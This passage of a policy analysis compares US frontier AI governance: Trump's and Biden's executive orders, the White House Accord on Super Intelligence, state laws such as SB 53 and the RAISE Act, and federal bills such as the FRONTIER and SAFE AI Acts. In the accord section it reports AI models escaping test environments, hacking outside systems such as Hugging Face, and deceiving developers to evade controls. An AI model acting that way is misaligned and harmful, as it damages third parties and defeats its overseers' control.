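Some tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but the two presidents differed on almost every important choice about frontier models.

| | Order 14110 (Biden, 2023) | Order 14409 (Trump, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' duty | Compulsory reports | Voluntary access |
| Which models | Mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
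| Risks | Biological weapons, hacking, autonomous influence on events, self-replication | Hacking |
| Lead agencies | Commerce Department, through BIS and NIST | Treasury, NSA and CISA |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures, owners of weights, companies' test results, locations of large clusters | The model itself, for its own tests |
| When | From the planning of a training run onward | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
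| Power to stop a release | None | None in the order |

Trump's capability threshold addresses the main criticism of Biden's compute threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. A compute threshold at that level would not cover those models, however good they were at hacking, but a capability threshold could. But a developer cannot work out for itself before training whether a classified threshold applies. It has to ask the NSA, and officials can answer reliably only once there is something to test.

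The government also gets better evidence about each model it sees. Biden's order relied on companies' accounts of whatever tests they had run, whereas officials with access to a model can test it themselves. However, they see the model only after the developer has paid to train it, and they learn nothing about planned training runs or projects whose developers don't participate.

The range of risks has narrowed most. A model that gave a novice real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. This gap is odd because officials were also worried in mid-2026 that frontier models could speed up work on biological weapons, according to Axios. The Congressional Research Service describes a broader shift from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from attack.

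The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* contrasts Biden's "top-down regulatory approach" with Trump's "hand-in-hand" work with industry. The contrast is accurate for the compulsory reports, which have not returned, but weak for testing, because AISI's tests of Claude and o1 were also voluntary. Trump's order revives Biden's policy of voluntary testing, moves it to the security agencies and limits it to one danger.

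Critics who consider the new system a weaker substitute point to its gaps. The Congressional Research Service says the system could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. It adds that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems creates a target for hackers. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for its clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

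The framework may not be truly voluntary. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. A developer that skips the review therefore takes a risk, even though the order itself contains no threat. This pressure may secure more cooperation than Biden's reporting duty did, but it depends on a disputed reading of export law and on what officials decide in each case. Companies have no published standard to meet and cannot know in advance what would prompt a letter.

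### The White House accord

During the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computers. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta also disclosed a testing incident. Executive Order 14409 was poorly suited to this problem because it provides for a review shortly before release, and these incidents happened while the companies were still testing the models.

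On 29 September Trump brought the companies' leaders to the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. That day he also told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

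The text takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
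2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts.

The accord covers more risks than Trump's June order, which makes it closer to Biden's. It also starts with training, so it could in principle catch a model that escapes during a test. The closest precedent is the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023, which Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House (2024). Of the six signatories in 2026, only xAI had not made those commitments. The 2023 commitments included outside testing of models, and the accord adds regular audits of a company's controls and a role for its board. But the audit reports go to the company's own directors,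 and Mascellino mentions no promise to show them to the government or the public. In 2023 the companies did promise to publish what their major models could and could not do.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The text says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would stick with self-regulation.

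For two months the accord had no timetable. On 3 December the chairs of the administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for its four main goals, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies have until the end of December to hire outside auditors. They are to establish minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), which cites the White House. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have an agreed standard to audit against. The companies will choose their own auditors, and the accord provides no penalty for missing a deadline.

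## State laws and federal bills on frontier AI

Neither Biden's order nor its revocation limited what states could require of AI developers, and by July 2026 three states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes these laws as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In 2026, Congress debated whether to copy, override or go beyond them.

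### California's two attempts

California's legislature passed its first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, while Order 14110 was still in force. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, hire outside auditors every year and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in risky settings.

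Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, drew on their report for a milder successor, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies.

These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their model weights and respond to incidents. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that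 escapes its developer's control. The last category resembles the order's language on models that evade human control.

The state lists the topics that the framework must cover and leaves the rest to the company, but a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. This makes promises like those that companies gave the White House in 2023 enforceable. Every developer above the compute threshold must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments in that report and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models that they use only internally.

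SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel. The order had no such protection and did not require companies to report incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The version legislators had passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The amendments removed the ban, cut the fines by 90% and brought most of the text into line with California's law. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state had opened registration for large developers before the start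 date.

| | Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for general models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Who has the main duties | Companies training such models; owners of large clusters | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
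| Safety measures | Reported to BIS in confidence | Published | Published |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 and a year in prison, for willful refusal to answer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| In effect | Until 20 January 2025 | From 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |

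Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. It follows the same pattern as the other two laws but also requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such duty in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company's staff did what its framework describes, whereas California relies mainly on the company's own account and on employees willing to contradict it.

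Unlike the order, the state laws do not require developers to report training runs in advance or owners to report large computing clusters, and they set no lower threshold for biological models. California may therefore not learn of a model until its developer starts using it internally or releases it. However, the public can read the frameworks and model reports, while BIS kept every answer to its 2024 survey secret.

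None of the three states set a compute threshold below 10^26 operations, although the weakness of that threshold was already well known. California counts post-training and other later modifications toward the total, which settles a question the order left open. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly fell below the threshold even with post-training, so SB 53 probably did not require a report on them. California's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting in January 2027.

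### SB 53 in its first year

Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, and only from large developers. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue, so the law's main deterrents are probably bad publicity and the risk that a violation will be used against the company in other lawsuits.

In an early public accusation, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. The dispute shows a weakness in enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise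 less or to word their promises vaguely, because vague promises are harder to break.

Outsiders can see little of how the state uses the law. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad. Ziosi's dozen co-authors include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, so the report is partly an assessment by people who shaped the policy.

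The incidents of summer 2026 exposed a gap in SB 53's definitions. The law treats loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer is reportable without an injury, but only if it does so to get around controls and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, apparently without hurting anyone or causing anything close to $1 billion in damage. A company could therefore argue that it didn't have to report such an event to California, even though many people would expect the law to cover it.

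### The December 2025 order against state laws

Many Republicans in Washington wanted to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language to preempt state AI laws by November. Congress left that language out of the year's defense bill.

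Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose part of their funding from a $42 billion federal broadband program, and other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants. Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and told his advisers to draft legislation for Congress.

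The order could not cancel state laws, for the same reason that Biden could not command AI developers directly. Only the Constitution, a federal statute or an agency acting under one can displace a state law, and no federal statute regulated frontier models. The task force therefore needed other arguments, one of which was that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs even though most of the pork came from other states.

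A free speech argument may be stronger. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to publish reports on how they handle subjects such as hate speech and disinformation. An AI developer could argue that SB 53 likewise forces it to publish opinions about risk. California could answer that safety procedures are closer to ordinary business facts, which states have more freedom to make companies disclose. The funding conditions raise a separate problem, because courts generally expect Congress, which controls federal spending, to have authorized them.

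The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026. In its best-known action, it joined an xAI lawsuit in April against a Colorado statute on discrimination by AI systems, which was not a frontier AI law. Colorado's legislature replaced the statute with a narrower one the following month. Trump's order may have discouraged other states from acting, but it did not stop the three whose frontier AI laws most resemble Biden's policy. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after Trump signed the order, Illinois passed SB 315 despite it, and SB 53 remained in force.

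In March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations, which included barring states from regulating AI development.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Obernolte had sponsored one of the failed 2024 bills to give AISI a statutory basis. The 269-page draft also covered workers, cybersecurity and research, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

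The bipartisan draft would have required developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow safety frameworks, much as California does, but with stronger penalties of up to $1 million per day, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. It would also have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for the frameworks.

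Each large developer would also have had to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by CAISI, to continually assess whether its safeguards were adequate. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, argues that private verifiers would be more agile than a federal regulator. The draft would have established CAISI in statute, authorized $100 million a year for it, nearly seven times its current $15 million, and let it pay technical experts above the normal civil-service scale. Officials could have compelled disclosure, audits and verification, and taken companies that refused to court, but Trahan's office listed no power to stop a dangerous model.

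In return, the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the bill would preempt some state laws, such as California's requirement to publish summaries of training data, and "federalize" others, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Roll Call pointed out that the bill made no such distinction. Either way, states would have lost their own versions of these laws, though their attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal one. The draft would not have preempted state laws on how people use AI, or product liability and other general laws.

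The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another advocacy group, welcomed the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding the states. The three-year limit was meant to answer such objections by forcing Congress to revisit the subject. But three years is a long time in AI, and states could not have responded to new dangers from model development during that period.

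### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's hacking incident was in the news. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. She said such incidents "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

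The FRONTIER Act, whose initials stand for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting, sorts developers into three groups. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties of each:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
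| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a framework; pass a yearly audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier for continuous assessment |

The bill measures revenue and spending over three years. Counting spending closes a gap in the state laws, since a start-up can spend billions on training before it has many customers. The bill's definition of an incident is also broader than California's. It includes theft of model weights and loss of control, and Trahan's summary lists no requirement that anyone be hurt.

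A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules and license the verifiers. This official could raise the compute threshold but, according to Trahan's summary, could not lower it. Biden's order, by contrast, let the secretary of commerce replace the threshold altogether. The ban on lowering the threshold protects small developers from gradually expanding regulation, but only Congress could lower it as training methods improve.

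The most important addition would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding, last 90 days and be renewable only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million per day, and willful violations would be crimes.

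Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter about Fable 5, six weeks earlier, had none of these safeguards. Under the FRONTIER Act, he would have had to explain the danger and say what would end the restrictions. He might also have lost the case, because the bill counts help with weapons or hacking only if it is "not otherwise publicly available", and Anthropic maintained that weaker models could do the same things. The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. BIS could still try to use export controls by citing another reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals.

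A developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which gives the verifier a motive to be lenient. The bill tries to limit this problem through licensing, a ban on material misrepresentation and a yearly report from Congress's auditors on whether verifiers are independent. Verifiers would also have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent verifiers could easily disagree, because they would be weighing uncertain commercial and scientific benefits against a small chance of many deaths.

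The July bill's preemption of state law was narrower than the June draft's. It would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and verification, and incident reports. California's rule on training data would presumably have survived, but SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 were explicit targets. Congresswoman Lori Trahan's summary gave no expiry date for this preemption. Within a week her office had published a collection of endorsements, *What They're Saying*. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have nowhere to report a violation.

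### Stronger bills in the autumn

Other proposals gave the government more direct control. On the day Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on another House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm), according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

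Two days after that report, a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026). The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards, with mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. In a joint letter in 2024, ARI and the technology industry had asked only for an institute to do voluntary testing.

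Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. After the Fable episode, Anthropic had good commercial reasons to want limits on the government's power, though it had also said that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent statute.

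On 19 November Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that drops the provision that had most angered her own party, the preemption of stronger state laws. The bill keeps the private verifiers and the power to block dangerous models but contains no binding federal safety standards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte, who had been her main Republican partner, has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking.

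The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It proposed mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. Maloy also stressed that Utah and other states could set their own safeguards, which suggests that some Republicans oppose preemption to protect state authority.

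The sponsors followed with a full draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The draft goes furthest in replacing companies' judgment with the government's. According to Hashim and his co-authors, federal evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or even internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the secretary of commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions that harmed third parties, as OpenAI's models did when they hacked Hugging Face.

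CAISI could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or the resources it puts into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. The purpose is to control recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The SAFE AI Act would let officials tell companies to go more slowly, whereas under Biden's order they could only ask about training plans.

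Most of these powers would start 18 months after the bill became law, although the secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately. The delay would give CAISI time to hire evaluators and write standards, which a body with a budget of $15 million could not do quickly. But Trump issued his own order on frontier testing less than 18 months after revoking Biden's order.

In the same period, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a third bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That fairly describes the pressure on Anthropic in June, but Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

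| Proposal | Who assesses the models | Power to stop a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Private verifiers | None listed by Trahan's office | Preempted for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Private verifiers | Temporary emergency orders | Preempted |
| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Private verifiers | Yes | Allowed |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Government evaluators | Emergency orders; blocked releases | Allowed |
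| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | No release without approval | Allowed |

### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has passed none of these bills. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and Beyer says its sponsors are collecting advice on the wording. Democrats will control the new Congress, which makes a vote on the bills more likely. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes, so supporters will still need Republican support.

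Preemption is the hardest issue for the parties to settle. In June even the leading Democratic sponsor accepted it in exchange for a federal law, but by December none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws. The White House still wants one national standard, as do many companies, which would otherwise have to follow different rules in each state. A compromise might preempt only state laws that duplicate the federal one, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act was meant to do. ARI and its allies would probably reject that unless the federal standards were much stronger than California's.

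The sponsors also disagree about who should judge whether a model is safe. Private verifiers could start sooner and would cost the government less, but they depend on the companies they assess. Government evaluators don't have this conflict of interest, but they need annual funding from Congress and technical staff whom AI companies can pay far more. The bills' supporters agree more on emergency powers than on everyday supervision. This is a large change from 2024, when even a bill for voluntary testing failed.

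Committees will compete for control of the legislation too. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that House leaders sent the bill first to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which both Obernolte and Trahan sit, and also to the Science Committee. Energy and Commerce is the natural committee for business regulation and preemption. The Science Committee oversees NIST, and therefore CAISI, and handled the 2024 bill on AISI. If Energy and Commerce leads, the legislation is more likely to center on a new regulator, while the Science Committee has more reason to build up CAISI. In the Senate, Ted Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee.

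## Whether a statute would have lasted longer

In November 2024, Nicol Turner Lee wrote for Brookings that Biden's order needed support from Congress to "safeguard it from partisanship". Less than three months later, Trump revoked the order with one line in a list of 78 presidential actions.

The order was arguably weaker than a statute even while it was in force, because companies and officials could not rely on it to last. Reports on frontier models are most useful when they continue for years, because officials can then compare each model with earlier ones. Trump first promised to cancel the order five weeks after Biden signed it, so developers and BIS knew almost from the start that the reporting requirement might last little more than a year. That gave companies little reason to hire people to write reports and BIS little reason to recruit specialists to read them. Biden could not have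 fixed this with better drafting, because no president can prevent a successor from revoking an executive order.

### Undoing an order, a rule and a statute

| Instrument | What ends it | Must anyone give reasons? | Fastest route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A later order | No | The same day |
| Agency guidance | A decision by the agency | Sometimes, if people have come to rely on it | Days |
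| Final rule | A new rule, normally after public comment | Yes, and a court can reject them | Several months |
| Recent final rule | A resolution of Congress that the president signs | No | Weeks |
| Statute | A new statute, or a court ruling against it | Congress need not | Usually years, if it happens at all |

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs how agencies make decisions, does not apply to the president, so no court could use it to review whether Trump had good reasons for revoking Biden's order. Agencies do have to justify their decisions. In 1983, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that the Reagan administration could not drop a safety rule on airbags and automatic seat belts without a reasoned explanation.

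The Supreme Court went further in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The case concerned DACA, a program that let some 700,000 immigrants who had arrived as children stay and work in the country. The Obama administration had created it in 2012 with a memo and no rulemaking, according to Ballotpedia. Even so, the justices ruled 5–4 that the first Trump administration had not properly explained its decision to end the program. They sent the matter back to the department, which was free to try again with better reasons. A duty to give reasons therefore slows a new administration and gives opponents a chance to catch its mistakes, but it does not make a policy permanent.

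Congress has a faster way to remove a recent rule. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, repeal needs only a simple majority in each chamber and the president's signature, so a Senate minority cannot block it by demanding 60 votes. A new Congress can also repeal rules from roughly the last 60 working days of the old one. Congress used this procedure 20 times before 2025, mostly soon after the White House changed parties, and used it to overturn more than a dozen of Biden's rules in the first half of 2025.

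### If BIS had finished its reporting rule

If BIS had published a final reporting rule in December 2024, Trump's revocation of the order would not have cancelled it, because BIS had also cited the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order delegating the Act's powers as authority. Companies would probably still have owed a quarterly notice on 15 April 2025.

Congress could have stopped the reports first. In January 2025 it could use a fast-track procedure to repeal agency rules finalized since about August 2024. BIS did not propose its reporting rule until 9 September, so any final version would have been recent enough to repeal this way. Republicans had the votes, though they might have used their limited floor time on other rules, since this one affected so few companies.

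Repeal by Congress would have limited the government more than the revocation did. After Congress repeals a rule, an agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a new law allows it. BIS could probably still have sent occasional surveys, but an administration that later decided it wanted regular reports would have needed a new law.

If Congress had left the rule alone, BIS could have repealed it through a new rulemaking. The DPA exempts its rules from the ordinary procedure but requires at least 30 days of public comment, so BIS might have finished within a few months. It would have had to give a reasoned explanation of why information it called necessary for national defense in 2024 was no longer needed. A new administration could have argued that the reports burdened companies too much for what they revealed.

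Probably no court would have reviewed those reasons. The DACA case reached the Supreme Court because the immigrants and the University of California stood to lose something definite when the program ended. The companies that had to report would have welcomed the end of the rule. Members of the public had no right to read the confidential reports, so they would have struggled to show that losing the reports injured them in a way a court could remedy.

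BIS could also have kept the rule but stopped sending the questions that were to follow each company's notice. It would then have learned little beyond which companies planned large training runs.

Some of these dangers came from the pace of work under the order, and a faster agency could have avoided them. If BIS had proposed the reporting rule in January 2024, together with its cloud rule, and finished it by July, the rule would have been too old for fast repeal in 2025. That would have been fast for a new kind of rule, but the actual proposal had a comment period of only a month.

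### If Congress had enacted the reports

If Congress had written section 4.2 into the defense bill it passed in December 2023, with text saying the secretary of commerce "shall" collect the reports, Trump could not have cancelled the duty on his first day. Republicans held 53 Senate seats in 2025, so repeal would ordinarily have needed at least seven votes from outside the party. The special procedure for budget bills would have been hard to use because the duty had almost no effect on spending or taxes.

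The Senate's near-unanimous refusal in July 2025 to ban state AI regulation suggests that it would have lacked the votes to repeal a statute, although some senators were defending the states' authority rather than AI rules. The duty to report would probably have remained law, though the government might not have enforced it.

On the day he revoked Biden's order, Trump also suspended enforcement of a statute, which he had no power to revoke. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business by 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it two days before the deadline. On 20 January Trump told the attorney general not to enforce it for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well advanced. Trump prolonged the pause several times,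 and a deal did not close until January 2026.

Courts offer little help against non-enforcement. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that Texas and Louisiana could not sue to make the Biden administration arrest more immigrants, though the states argued that federal statutes required the arrests. A company that benefits from non-enforcement has no reason to sue.

An unenforced statute still has some force, however. Apple and Google did not restore TikTok to their app stores until mid-February 2025, after the attorney general had assured them in writing that they would not be punished. The law set penalties of up to $5,000 per user, and the government generally has five years to seek them, which is longer than a presidential term. ByteDance eventually gave up majority control of the American business. If Biden had issued an order instead of Congress passing a law, Trump could have removed the pressure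 completely.

A dormant statute would have put less pressure on AI developers. Fines for failing to report would have been small under the DPA's existing terms, and few companies would have volunteered sensitive information to an agency that did not want it. The statute's main benefit would have come in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed officials and they could have revived an existing duty to report planned training.

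They might not have done so. They had the survey power in section 705 throughout, and BIS still conducts surveys. According to Newsroom America, the Pentagon announced in November 2026 that it and BIS would survey about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to 3D printing for defense. Nothing public shows that BIS sent AI developers a similar survey. Officials preferred voluntary access to models and, later, an export-control letter.

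### Expiry, money and aging

Statutes can also expire. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, when Congress first renewed the DPA in 1953, it let four of the seven titles expire, including those that granted powers to set prices and wages and to requisition property. The remaining titles lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again for six weeks in the autumn of 2025. Congress has since renewed the act for less than a year at a time, and it now apparently expires on 11 December 2026.

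A short lapse does not erase everything done under a law. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority over other customers' orders, but they could continue to carry out existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act lapse effects on rated contracts and orders*. The survey power in section 705 continues for two years after the Act expires. A new reporting duty would have had the same protection only if Congress had placed it in that section or given it similar wording. Otherwise it could have lapsed for six weeks without a vote to repeal it.

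Expiring laws tend to survive when someone wants them renewed. The DPA has many such supporters. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the administration has spent part of a $1 billion fund under the Act on a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants. A law that protects companies from liability when they share information about cyberattacks is also due to expire on 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Few companies would lobby as hard to renew a law that only required them to write reports. A reporting requirement would last longer if it had no expiry date, or if it were a minor clause in an act that industry needs.

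A statute might also have lacked money, because Congress can authorize a program without funding it. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $15.65 billion for the National Science Foundation in fiscal year 2024, but Congress provided only about $9 billion. Collecting reports is cheap, but understanding them takes experts whom AI companies also want to hire. Executive orders are even more constrained, since a president cannot use one to spend more than Congress has provided. The Congressional Research Service notes that Trump's 2026 order on frontier testing also relies on existing appropriations.

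A federal statute could also have preempted stronger state laws in exchange for a light federal reporting duty, as the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would have done. California might then have been unable to enforce SB 53. If the federal law also went unenforced, the public would have had less protection than it got from the revoked order and the state laws that followed. A president cannot easily override state laws, as Trump's December 2025 order showed, but Congress can preempt them with a single clause in a statute.

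Because statutes are hard to change, their mistakes also last. Dionne (2016) studied reports that statutes require agencies to send to Congress. Many become useless with time, but repealing them takes political effort, and more of it under divided government. Those reports come from agencies, not companies, but a reporting duty with a fixed compute threshold would be hard to change for the same reason. If Congress had set the threshold at 10^26 operations in 2023, the duty would not have covered several leading models by 2026.

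Congress can avoid this by letting an agency adjust the threshold. But a secretary who dislikes the duty can then raise the threshold until no model reaches it. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act was especially vulnerable because it would have let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A safer design would limit changes in both directions, or require the agency to cover a minimum number of leading developers.

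### How long executive orders last

New presidents leave most of their predecessors' orders in place, although the fragility argument assumes they routinely cancel them. About three quarters of the nearly 6,500 executive orders issued between 1937 and January 2021 have never been revoked.

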